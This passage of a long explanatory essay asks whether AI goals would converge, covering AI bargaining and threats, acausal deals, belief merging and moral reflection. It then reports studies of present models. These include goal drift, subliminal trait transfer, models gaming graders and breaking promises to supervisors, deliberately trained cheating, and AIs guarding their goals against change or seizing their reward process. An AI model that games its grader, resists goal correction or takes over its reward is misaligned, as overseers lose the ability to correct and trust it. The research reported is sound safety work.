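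Forethought also expects superintelligence to make contracts "iron-clad" and trading costs very small. That would weaken Dai's case for merging, which depends on trade being costly. AIs that could rely on contracts might get most of the benefits of a merger while keeping their own goals.

Bargaining also rewards threats. In the Nash example, the paperclip maker might commit to fighting so destructively that its own fallback fell from 50 to 45 and the thumbtack maker's fell from 20 to 0. The Nash solution would then move to about 83 trillion paperclips and 56 trillion thumbtacks. If they avoided war, the threat would gain the paperclip maker nearly 3 trillion paperclips.

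Other threats exploit what the victim cares about. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. To someone who thinks suffering matters far more than happiness, threats carried out with even a small fraction of the galaxy's resources could outweigh everything good in it. AIs with this view might also refuse to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to AIs that are willing to make them. The weight each AI's goal gets in a merged goal may therefore depend on how willing that AI is to do harm, as well as how strong it is.

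### Deals between AIs that never meet

AIs in separate galaxy groups will eventually be unable to send each other anything, but some writers think they could still cooperate. Suppose one AI wants paperclips and the other wants thumbtacks, and each cares how much of its product exists anywhere in the universe. Each could make 100 units of its own product, or 90 of its own and 30 of the other's, because some of its stars suit the other product better. If both AIs make both products, each ends up with 120 units of what it wants. If only one does, it gets 90 and the other gets 130.

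An AI that considers only what its actions cause will not share, since nothing it does can affect the other region. But if the two AIs reason in nearly the same way, each can treat its own choice as evidence about the other's. Let *q* be the probability that they choose alike. Sharing has an expected value of 90 + 30*q*, and not sharing has an expected value of 100 + 30(1 − *q*). Sharing is therefore better if *q* is above two thirds. Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2017 that agents whose decisions are correlated in this way should cooperate across the universe by acting on a compromise between their values.

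Alexander's essay goes further and describes a scenario in which superintelligences in different universes work out what others like them probably want, and each replaces its own values with the average. Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*, a commentary on the essay, gives reasons to doubt that all of them would join. An AI that started out considering only the effects of its actions might redesign itself many times without ever coming to value such deals. Others might make a pact with one partner and ignore the rest.

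How to calculate the average is also unclear. If every individual counts equally, a civilisation can increase its influence by creating more individuals. If each universe's leading AI counts once, the AIs in the pact have to decide whether to include goals that never had a chance of winning anywhere. Issawiki adds that most civilisations may fail to give their AIs the goals they intended. The average would then contain many accidental goals and might look alien to everyone.

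*Acausal normalcy* suggests that a civilisation should work out what many distant civilisations would all value, including rules against harming one another, rather than look for individual partners. In 2024, Bostrom made a related proposal about a "cosmic host", meaning any powerful beings, such as advanced civilisations or superintelligent AIs, whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scales. If such a host exists, new AIs might have moral and practical reasons to follow its norms. But nobody has observed one, and an AI that guessed its norms wrongly could give up resources for nothing. An AI that cared only about its own galaxy would also have less reason to comply, unless the host could reward or punish it there.

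### Is a merged goal really shared?

Whether a compromise counts as convergence depends on what the AIs would do if they no longer needed it. Suppose the paperclip maker discovers a weapon that would let it take the whole galaxy safely. If it has only signed a treaty, it will want to use the weapon, because it still ranks a galaxy full of paperclips first. The treaty made its conduct converge with the thumbtack maker's but left its terminal goal unchanged. A joint AI would not want to use the weapon, because it values thumbtacks for their own sake.

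A full merger is therefore convergence of terminal goals as defined earlier, because all copies of the joint AI rank futures in the same order. It can also reconcile goals that refer to "I". If two lineages each want "my lineage" to flourish, the joint AI can want both named lineages to flourish, with a weight for each, and all its copies will agree on what that means. Cooperation without contact usually doesn't make terminal goals converge. An AI that makes thumbtacks only because it expects a distant AI to make paperclips would stop if it learned that the other reasoned differently.

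AIs that merge their goals converge only with one another. AIs in another galaxy might merge the goals of happiness and pi, or paperclips and thumbtacks with the weights reversed. Mergers reduce the number of goals, but the goals that remain depend on which AIs met and how strong each one was.

If the balance of power changes after a treaty, the side that gained strength will want new terms. Suppose the fallbacks in the Nash example are swapped, so that the paperclip maker could now expect 20 trillion paperclips from a war and the thumbtack maker 50 trillion thumbtacks. The Nash solution becomes 60 trillion paperclips and 80 trillion thumbtacks. After a full merger, the same change has no effect, because no separate founder is left to demand more. The joint AI has the usual reason to preserve its goal, including the weights and any rule for settling bets.

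A lineage that expects to grow stronger may therefore delay merging. The thumbtack maker would get 60 trillion thumbtacks by merging now and 80 trillion by waiting for the balance of power to reverse. If waiting carries a probability *r* of a war that would leave it with an expected 20 trillion, it should wait only if *r* is below a third, so that 80 − 60*r* is more than 60. The paperclip maker could offer better terms for merging immediately, such as 70 trillion thumbtacks and about 71 trillion paperclips. The weights would then reflect each side's expected future power as well as its power when they merged.

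The joint AI may also meet new rivals and merge again. If it merges ten times and gives each new partner half the weight, each of its original goals will keep about a thousandth of its starting weight.

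## Would unlimited reflection lead different minds to the same goals?

AIs that never meet can't bargain over a merged goal, but they might still reach the same goal if every mind that thought long enough about what to want came to the same answer. This would be convergence in the limit of computation. Something similar happens with beliefs. Two astronomers who disagree about the age of a star will usually agree once they have enough data.

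### How shared evidence merges beliefs

In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about when beliefs must converge. It concerns two agents, P and Q, who assign probabilities to everything they might ever observe, watch the same stream of data and update by Bayes' rule, which moves probability towards the hypotheses that predicted the data best. The theorem assumes that P rules out everything that Q rules out, so that P(*A*) = 0 whenever Q(*A*) = 0, a condition called absolute continuity. If *dₙ* is the largest gap between the two agents' probabilities for any future event after *n* observations, then P must assign probability 1 to *dₙ* shrinking to zero. If Q also rules out everything that P does, both agents assign probability 1 to this.

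QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives the example of a sceptic and an optimist who watch flips of a biased coin. At first the sceptic gives heads a probability of 1/9 and the optimist 8/9. After *k* heads in *n* flips, these become (1 + *k*)/(9 + *n*) and (8 + *k*)/(9 + *n*), which differ by 7/(9 + *n*). The gap shrinks from 78 percentage points at the start to about one after 600 flips.

Agreement about the whole future takes longer. In a simulation with a coin that landed heads 65% of the time, *dₙ* was still 0.23 after 600 flips, because the agents still disagreed about the exact long-run share of heads. For this coin, *dₙ* is roughly 5.85/√*n*, so reaching 0.01 takes about 340,000 flips.

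The proof tracks the ratio of the probability P gave to the data so far to the probability Q gave to them. Under Q, the expected next value of this ratio always equals its present value, and a non-negative sequence with this property must settle down. If the agents still disagreed about the future, later data would favour one of them and move the ratio again, so once it has settled, they must be making nearly the same predictions. Absolute continuity rules out the ratio growing forever under P.

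Without absolute continuity, agents who see the same evidence may never come to agree. Suppose one AI is certain that a coin lands heads exactly 40% of the time and another is certain of 60%. Each thinks any finite sequence of flips is possible, yet after a billion flips their predictions are still 20 points apart. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, argue that rationality doesn't require absolute continuity, and prove that under a slightly weaker condition an agent should expect either consensus or the greatest possible disagreement.

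Open-minded AIs could meet the condition. If Q includes P's method of prediction as one hypothesis with positive probability *w*, then Q(*A*) is at least *w* × P(*A*) for every event *A*, so any event with positive probability under P also has positive probability under Q. An AI that gave some weight to every method of prediction a computer could run would meet the condition for any rival that was a computer program.

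### Why goals don't merge in the same way

New data change the probabilities an agent uses to calculate expected utility, but not its utility function. A hypothesis loses probability when it predicts the data badly, but the goal of making paperclips doesn't predict anything, so no observation counts against it.

Suppose one AI wants to make paperclips and another wants to rid the universe of them. Both study the same asteroid until they are 99% sure that it is full of iron. The first AI then sends miners, and the second sends a bomb to keep the iron from being made into paperclips. They agree about the asteroid, but their goals are still opposed, and what they learned has only made them better at working against each other.

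Shared evidence can still settle disputes that look like clashes of values but depend on facts. Assadi imagines a socialist and a conservative who each distribute political literature to benefit the public. If they disagree mainly about which policies work, better social science might lead them to support the same ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill, in their 2025 Forethought essay on trade between moral views, accept that much human disagreement is of this kind and that superintelligent advisers could correct many factual and logical mistakes.

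But they also think that people's present agreement makes their values seem more alike than they are. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only the satisfaction of preferences both want to cure diseases, because good health serves both goals. With enough technology, the first might turn every life into undifferentiated bliss, with few preferences left to satisfy. The two would then want very different things, even if they agreed on every fact.

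### Moral truth as a common destination

Reflection could still lead to shared goals if minds discovered what was worth wanting as they discover what is true of stars. This argument has three premises:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them.
2. Minds that reflect for long enough discover these truths.
3. Discovering them moves a mind to act on them, even against its other goals.

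Some philosophers find evidence for moral truth in history. Michael Huemer points to the decline of slavery, torture and conquest, and thinks the simplest explanation for the rise of liberal values is that they are correct. Michael Smith argued in 1994 that moral debate has tended to produce agreement, and that the best explanation is that people were discovering moral truths.

Hassan replies in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* that people often come to agree for reasons that have nothing to do with truth. In an experiment from 1936, people in a dark room watched a spot of light that seemed to move. Their descriptions of the movement differed widely at first, but grew more alike when they had to give them in front of a group. Pressure can change moral views too. Forethought cites the Mormon Church, which prohibited polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the US government.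 Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

The philosopher Bernard Williams accepted that humans might come to agree about ethics, but denied that they would agree because of how things are, as scientists can. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) calls agreement between different observers arguably our best available proxy for objectivity. Agreement is a much better proxy if the observers haven't influenced one another. Human history can't provide a test with such independent observers. But if AIs from a thousand unconnected civilisations all reached the same ethics, neither conformity nor a shared history could explain it.

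If moral truths exist, a superintelligence might get much further than humans in finding them. Bostrom has compared human philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do the job at all. But intelligence may not help if no evidence bears on the question. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem covers only questions that the data eventually settle, a condition that Nielsen and Stewart state explicitly. Suppose one AI is 90% sure that only happiness matters, and another is 90% sure that wisdom matters as well. Both moral theories predict the same telescope readings, so after a billion years of astronomy each AI will still be 90% sure of its own theory.

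Huemer argues that we can know moral truths by reason, as we know mathematical ones. Mathematicians agree because anyone can check a proof, but a proof shows only what follows from its axioms. AIs that started from different moral axioms could reason perfectly and still reach different conclusions. To argue that they would converge, a realist therefore also needs some moral starting points that every sufficiently good reasoner would accept.

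### Does moral belief have to motivate?

An AI that knew the moral truth might not care about it. Philosophers disagree about whether this is possible. Internalists hold that anyone who believes stealing is wrong must be at least somewhat more averse to stealing as a result, while externalists hold that someone could sincerely believe it without becoming any more averse.

If externalism is right, AIs could all agree about ethics and still pursue different goals. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips could work out a correct moral theory, perhaps to predict its neighbours' behaviour, and go on making paperclips. If internalism is right, moral beliefs would pull the AI away from that goal, so it has a reason to avoid learning what is moral. Forethought compares this to people who would rather not hear a lecture about their duty to give to charity.

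Internalism also doesn't guarantee that the moral motive is strong. But even a weak motive could determine how an AI uses most of a galaxy if its other wants were easily satisfied. Suppose an AI owns 100 billion stars. Keeping *x* of them for itself is worth 1,000 × ln *x* to it, and each star it devotes to the moral good is worth 1. An extra star for itself is worth 1,000/*x*, which falls to 1 when it has kept 1,000 stars. It would therefore devote the other 99.999999% to the moral good, and so would AIs with quite different private wants that were just as easily satisfied.

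Moorhouse and MacAskill find this argument only partly convincing for very rich people. Some private wants don't diminish. For example, a person might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000. They also note that the world's billionaires could earn $800 billion a year from their roughly $16 trillion at a 5% return, but give away only about $50 billion. A paperclip maker that values every paperclip equally always wants more, so a weak moral motive might not change what it does with even one star.

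If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is true, intelligence does not guarantee moral motivation. Smith, by contrast, thinks the desires of fully rational creatures would converge. The philosopher Peter Singer similarly suggested in 1981 that the capacity to reason leads people from concern for their own group towards a universal point of view.

The two sides partly mean different things by "reason." Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He allows that there might be moral truths that would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, but an AI could excel at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. Such an AI wouldn't be fully rational by Smith's standard, but it could build probes just as well as one that was. To argue for convergence, the realist has to show that minds can't become powerful without also becoming rational in Smith's sense.

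A critic of the thesis could reply that a mind clever enough to question all its beliefs about physics would also question its goals. A mind that wanted paperclips could ask whether they are worth wanting, but it would answer yes if it judged by that goal.

Still, the orthogonality thesis doesn't rule out convergence. If reflection gave each AI even a small chance of adopting moral goals in any given year, nearly all of them could eventually do so, provided that they all kept reflecting and nothing made them abandon those goals.

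Moral realism leads most directly to convergence for AIs that already want to do whatever is good. Forethought describes two ways in which Alice might want to help the poor. She might simply want to help them, even if she learned that something else was better. Or she might want to do what is best and believe that helping the poor is best, in which case she would change course if she found she was wrong. Two AIs with the second kind of motive share a terminal goal from the start and disagree only about what it requires. If moral truths exist and both AIs can find them, they will come to want the same future in detail, and their moral beliefs won't need to give them a new motive.

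### When each mind follows its own idealised values

Even if there are no moral truths of this kind, an agent could still be wrong about what it wants, for example because it had missed a fact or never considered an argument. Many philosophers therefore hold that what is valuable for an agent is what it would want after some ideal process of learning and reflection. Whether such agents converge depends on whether their ideal processes all lead to the same goals.

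Unlimited reflection would not make AIs with different explicit goals converge. A paperclip maker that learned everything there is to know would get better at making paperclips, but its goal would stay the same. Convergence is more plausible for minds like ours, whose values are a mix of conflicting habits, feelings and principles that reflection might reconcile.

Forethought argues against convergence even under unlimited reflection, because ethics has too many free parameters. Suppose two people become classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible total of happiness. They still have to agree on what counts as happiness, which sizes and types of brain produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including ones that no creature has ever had. Other views raise further questions, such as whether beauty matters if nobody sees it and how to weigh it against pleasure.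 If there is no moral truth, no fact makes one answer correct. If two minds had an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each of 50 such questions, they would have about a 0.5% chance of agreeing on all of them.

How much a disagreement matters depends on what each mind can build. Two lineages might both want happiness but prefer it in different kinds of brain. They would nearly always agree on which of two random futures was better, since both prefer happy minds to bare rock or paperclips. But each would want to fill every star system with its own favourite kind of brain, and might see little value in the other's. They would disagree about which futures are best, and those are the ones powerful AIs would be trying to create.

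A mind can reflect on its goals in different ways. It has to decide how much consistency matters, how much to trust its intuitions when they conflict with a simple theory, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far it is willing to move from its present values. Two minds that start with the same values could make these choices differently and end up with different goals.

Even a single mind might have no unique idealised values, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in a 2021 work cited by Forethought. In one of his cases, a novel contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists, and it is unclear whether an altruist's ideal reflection should include reading it. The altruist would call the change brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards. If ideal reflection is defined by the altruist's present attitudes, it may carry over present mistakes. If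 it is defined by the idealised attitudes, the definition is circular, since both the altruist who avoided the novel and the egoist who read it would approve of how they got there. Two copies of one AI could therefore settle on opposite goals, each convinced that it had reflected properly.

Carlsmith also points out how strange a fully informed version of someone would be. It might need a brain the size of a galaxy and recommend things the original person couldn't understand. That person would have to decide whether to trust it, and different people might reasonably decide differently.

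### A random walk or a common pull

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to walking. People who walk ten metres from the same spot in different directions are still close together, but after 100 miles even small differences in direction will leave them far apart. People today have done very little moral reflection, so their agreement may show only that they haven't gone far yet. With advanced technology, they could also redesign themselves and take advice from AIs with different training and personalities, which could widen their differences.

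The walkers keep drifting apart unless something draws them back. Suppose two of them start together and take one-metre steps in random directions. The typical distance between them after *n* steps is √(2*n*) metres. Now suppose that before each step, each walker also moves 1% of the way back to a common point.

| Steps taken | Typical distance with no pull | Typical distance with a 1% pull |
|---|---|---|
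| 100 | 14 metres | 9 metres |
| 10,000 | 141 metres | 10 metres |
| 1 million | 1.4 kilometres | 10 metres |

A weak pull is enough to keep the walkers together forever, much as the earlier rule that halved differences between goals kept random errors from building up. The random walk illustrates what happens if nothing draws reflecting minds together, but that is an assumption of the model, not a result. Moral truths could provide the pull if minds could find them and cared about them.

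Experience might also lead different minds to the same goals. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss a view on which goodness is a property of certain experiences, and having such an experience inclines a mind to believe that it is good. AIs that could feel pleasure might then all come to value it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this view has some merit but wouldn't be confident in it. The argument also wouldn't apply to AIs that felt nothing, and an AI might conclude only that its own pleasure was good, and so compete with every other AI that wanted pleasure for itself.

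### Hopes for agreement among humans

Convergence may be easier for minds that start out similar. Yudkowsky (2004) hoped that people's wishes would converge. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he proposed giving a powerful AI the goal of predicting what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be, and acting on the wishes that converged.

Coherent extrapolated volition doesn't require people to agree about everything. As Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes the proposal, the AI would act only to the extent that most existing humans, once idealised, would predictably want the same things. For instance, nearly everyone might want to avoid being turned into paperclips. If idealised humans agreed on little else, the AI would do little more than prevent that. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*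 lists as one of the proposal's main problems that human values may not converge, and notes that Yudkowsky considered his essay on the proposal obsolete almost as soon as it came out.

If all the lineages from Earth had this goal, with the same records of humanity and the same method of idealising it, they would agree from the start. But AIs that another species built to the same design would idealise their own makers, because "what our makers would want" refers to different makers in each case, just as "my country" refers to different countries when nationalists from different countries say it.

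Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that humans would converge with one another without also converging with aliens and AIs. They think a near-best future is a very narrow target, so shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to it. Only a feature of the world, such as much better arguments for the correct view, could do that, and it would lead aliens and AIs there too. They therefore think it more likely that either there is almost no convergence or many kinds of mind converge. I think this holds only if agreement has to be very precise. Humans could easily come to share a rough goal, such as a galaxy full of happy and varied lives, that no paperclip-making AI would adopt.

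### Would AIs that guard their goals reflect at all?

Reflection could draw minds towards a common goal only if they keep reflecting. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that many different values could last for millions of years, but allows that all philosophically ambitious institutions might eventually behave in very similar ways, whatever values they started with. If so, its claim about lasting variety would apply only to institutions that refused to investigate some philosophical questions. The essay gives moral realism and cooperation without contact as two possible causes of this similarity, but the second could make institutions behave alike while their terminal goals still differed.

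An AI with good reason to preserve its goals has reason to refuse unlimited reflection. Free information normally can't lower an agent's expected score, because the agent can ignore it. This no longer holds if the information might change what the agent wants. An AI built to make paperclips should therefore treat open-ended reflection like a risky redesign, and decline if a 10% gain in speed came with a 20% chance of losing its goal. It would do better to think freely about engineering without reconsidering its goal.

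The AI could let a sealed copy of itself do the reflecting. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that each person will eventually be able to run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years. But someone still has to decide whether to act on the results. In their example, a person buying a birthday present for their partner suspects that, after countless years of reflection, they would no longer think their partner's interests deserved special weight. Most people would buy the present anyway. If a paperclip-making AI's copy came back wanting happiness, the AI would probably treat this as a warning about which arguments to avoid.

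People may restrict their reflection too. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook, and ask them how to act on it rather than whether it is wrong. An AI built to serve a religion or a nation might likewise reflect for a billion years and become extremely sophisticated without questioning its creed. Open-ended reflection would appeal mainly to minds that are unsure what they want, or that want to do what is good and know they might be wrong about what is good.

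Even these minds have reason to be cautious about reflection. Forethought warns that some ideas might be so infectious that almost anyone who considered them would adopt them and then stop changing. If many lineages came across the same such idea, they would converge on it whether or not it was true. Lineages that feared such ideas might stop reflecting early, at different points and with different goals.

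If only some lineages reflect freely, even perfect agreement among them has a limited effect. In the earlier example, ten lineages with ten different goals each hold a tenth of the galaxy's stars. If three of them reflect and reach the same goal while the other seven keep their own, the chance that two randomly chosen probes share a goal rises from 10% to 16%.

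## What do present AI systems show about goal drift and convergence?

Researchers can already test whether better language models have more similar preferences and whether an AI keeps its goal through a long task, though they can't observe how AIs would reflect or compete over the very long run.

### Do more capable models want similar things?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked about pairs in both orders and fitted a utility function to each model's answers. Each outcome *x* has an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*), and the model prefers *x* to *y* with probability

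Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)))

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below *z*. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, AI property rights have 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model picks the parrot 84% of the time.

These utility functions fitted the answers of more capable models better. The largest models preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. More capable models also had more similar utilities, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two models' utilities are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. The trend held across model families.

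Two models with very similar utilities can still rank some outcomes differently. Suppose their utilities follow bell curves centred on zero and have a cosine similarity of 0.9. They will rank a random pair of outcomes the same way with probability 1/2 + arcsin(0.9)/π, or about 86%, so they will disagree on roughly one pair in seven. They could also disagree most about the best outcomes, which matter most to an AI that can choose among many futures.

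Mazeika and colleagues think the models probably become more alike because they learn from much of the same text. If so, their similarity gives little reason to expect that AIs built by another species would agree with them. Someone could test this explanation by training increasingly capable models on separate bodies of text, written by groups with very different values, and checking whether the models still became more alike.

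It's also unclear how well the method measures goals. It requires a model to answer "A" or "B" even if the model has no preference. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but it may deny valuing one country's people more if asked directly. On open-ended questions, the largest models chose their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, which leaves many choices that the utilities don't explain. The list of outcomes also mixes ends and means. Two AIs might both want legal property rights, one to make paperclips and the other to relieve suffering, so some of the similarity could be instrumental convergence.

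Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, as the goal-preservation argument predicts, although they were only answering questions, not resisting any real change. Models moderately preferred outcomes in which AIs like themselves multiplied, but this preference didn't grow with capability.

Some preferences could shift without any change to the model. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o, like humans, discounts delayed money hyperbolically. Suppose an AI values a dollar *t* months away at 1/(1 + 0.1*t*) dollars now. It would choose $1,500 in five years, worth $214 now, over $1,000 in four years, worth $172. Four years later, it would want to switch to the $1,000, because the $1,500 would still be a year away and worth only $682.

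### Keeping an assigned goal through a long task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a fund in a simulated stock market. Each model had an assigned goal, such as minimising carbon emissions, while news stories and emails from investors pushed it towards a competing one, such as profit. The drift score is the share of its budget that a model invests according to its assigned goal without this pressure, minus the share it invests that way under pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

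When the instructions only stated the goal, every model drifted. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for models with the emissions goal, and from 0.51 to 0.93 for models with the profit goal. Telling the models to ignore everything except their goal nearly eliminated this drift.

A harder test was for early signs of intrinsification, in which a means becomes an end. The models had to make money for a while as a step towards cutting emissions, and then stop at the right point. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 simulated quarters of making money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went back to cutting emissions even after 64 quarters, when the record was more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Its only drift, if any, was a slight failure to sell its old shares.

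The models seem to have drifted mostly because they were imitating their own earlier behaviour, and not because they had come to value money for its own sake. When Arike and colleagues replaced the money-making phase with filler text of the same length, the models usually drifted much less. When the researchers kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's own replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. But most of the correlations supporting the imitation explanation were not statistically significant.

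*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, found less drift in newer models. Every model except GPT-4o mini kept the profit goal through 30 steps of pressure with almost no drift. The researchers then gave the newer models a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. After a longer run with a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. Many of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money correctly, but kept the shares that GPT-4o mini had bought for the old goal.

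A lineage could pass on errors through its records in this way, even if every machine ran perfect code. Forethought's proposal to reset AIs regularly would help, because the models' weights (the numbers they learn in training) never changed in these tests, so a fresh copy with a clean record would start again with the assigned goal. But Menon and colleagues ran each trading experiment only ten times, and small changes in the record often changed the result. Both studies also tested goals that models received as instructions, which may be easier to lose, or to restore, than goals learned in training.

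### When a model sets its own reward

Drift can go much further when training changes the weights. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, train itself by reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring answers more likely. The model answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself, and scored each answer from 0 to 9 without any criteria from the researcher.

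Zhong ran this 60 times, half with a question that included a statement that the model could shape itself and half with a plain request for a grade. The runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but all 60 resulting models were somewhat different. One wrote of its love for the universe, another expressed loyal support for the Party, and a third wrote that its own answers deserved full marks. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen, made by Alibaba, but afterwards one version called itself the Guardian Angel of China.

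This resembles the Markov chain with many possible endings, where early luck decides which one a lineage reaches. The result counts against the idea that self-revision leads any mind towards the same goals. But Zhong calls it a toy project, and a persona isn't necessarily a goal. Many of the trained models answered "Yes" to almost any question, so their claims to have feelings may mean little. A small model that can reward itself for nonsense is also a poor test of what careful reflection would do.

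### Traits that pass between related models

Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that one model can pick up another's traits from apparently unrelated data. In one example described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. When they trained a "student" model on those numbers, it sometimes became fond of cats too. The effect generally required the two models to start from the same or closely matched versions, according to TVOvermind's *Scientists Taught AI To Love Owls, Then Discovered Something Disturbing*.

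A short calculation suggests why a shared start matters. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount Δ. Their outputs on a set of inputs then differ by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* describes how outputs change with weights. One small training step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by about *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ, for some positive *η*. The dot product of this change with Δ is *η*|*J*Δ|², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher or stays at the same distance, even if the inputs have nothing to do with the trait. This argument fails if the two models start far apart, because their outputs then respond differently to changes in weights.

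Branches of one lineage could therefore become more alike by training on each other's routine data, such as star catalogues, while separate lineages stayed different. A corrupted branch could spread its new goal in the same way. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. If that is right, the spread of goals would depend on how AIs learn as well as on their descent. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trains models for customers, so outsiders can't easily check whether LoRA explains the effect that Cloud and colleagues reliably found in its GPT models.

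Models can also pick up traits from a judge whose scores are used to train them. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge with a particular trait scored material that models produced, such as number sequences, and the models were trained on those scores. In one set of 96 runs, the models moved on average 69% of the way towards the judge's preferred scores and picked up some of its trait, although their outputs changed very little overall. In 16 of 46 experimental conditions, the answers became so uniform that the scores stopped providing any training signal, but most of the transfer had already happened by then, and it lasted.

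### What training selects for

Training can also spread traits that no judge has. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive the Price equation from reinforcement learning, with a model's possible answers in place of organisms. They call the spread or suppression of traits that nobody meant to train "trait hitchhiking". Suppose a model gives 16 answers, eight of them flattering. Six of the flattering answers are correct, but only two of the others are. If training doubles the weight of every correct answer from 1 to 2, the flattering answers have a total weight of 14 and the others 10, so flattery rises from 50% to 58% although nobody rewarded it. In tests on language models, the equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes.

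One trait that might spread this way is aiming for high marks from the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, taken from early and late in one training run. They used thousands of invented documents to teach one copy of each version that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and to teach a second copy the reverse. They then gave both copies a task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

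| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it if the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version depended much more on what it thought the grader wanted. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on average about harmless matters such as quotation mark style, though the trend varied by test.

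This test can't show whether pleasing the grader had become a terminal goal. An AI that wanted paperclips might please its grader only to keep training from changing that goal. The result also may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect. But Højmark and colleagues cite related signs elsewhere, such as unspoken reasoning about graders, which increased while Anthropic trained Claude Fable 5.

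Training on varied tasks might favour reward-seeking, because working out what the grader wants helps on every kind of task. Suppose each success doubles the odds that a model uses the same strategy again. A habit that suits only one kind of task starts at odds of 1 to 1,000, and reward-seeking starts at 1 to a million. If the model trains on a single kind of task, the habit reaches even odds after about ten successes, when reward-seeking is still at about 1 to 1,000. If it trains on ten kinds of task in turn, reward-seeking reaches even odds after about 20 successes, when each habit has succeeded only twice and is at 1 to 250.

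*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In its toy model, reward-seeking can become dominant even from a very low starting probability if training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in that probability requires multiplying the variety by roughly the same factor. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common, which could help researchers test such arguments.

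A trait that an AI shows across many tasks may still not control all of its behavior. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude in environments that encouraged cheating. It often cheated on graded tasks, but elsewhere it behaved no worse than the ordinary version and still refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it would help with such things if the researchers told it that it was being graded and made the grader clearly visible.

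Even if every AI became a reward-seeker, their goals might not converge. "Whatever my grader rewards" is an indexical goal, so an AI whose grader counts paperclips would want different things from one whose grader counts thumbtacks. A probe light years from its makers might have no grader, and Højmark and colleagues point out that nothing would then keep a reward-seeker's behaviour in line with what its developers intended. It might try to take control of the reward process, like the hedonistic agent that exploited the bug in the chess program.

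Developers can also select against reward-seeking. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The security startup Gray Swan tested models across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time, and several models from other companies cheated at least 10% of the time.

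Good traits can spread and persist too. OpenAI researchers added a small amount of training that rewarded traits such as honesty and concern for human well-being. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks and that later harmful training eroded those traits less easily. This is some evidence that training can make a model's values more stable, although the developers chose those values.

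### From weeks of testing to millions of years

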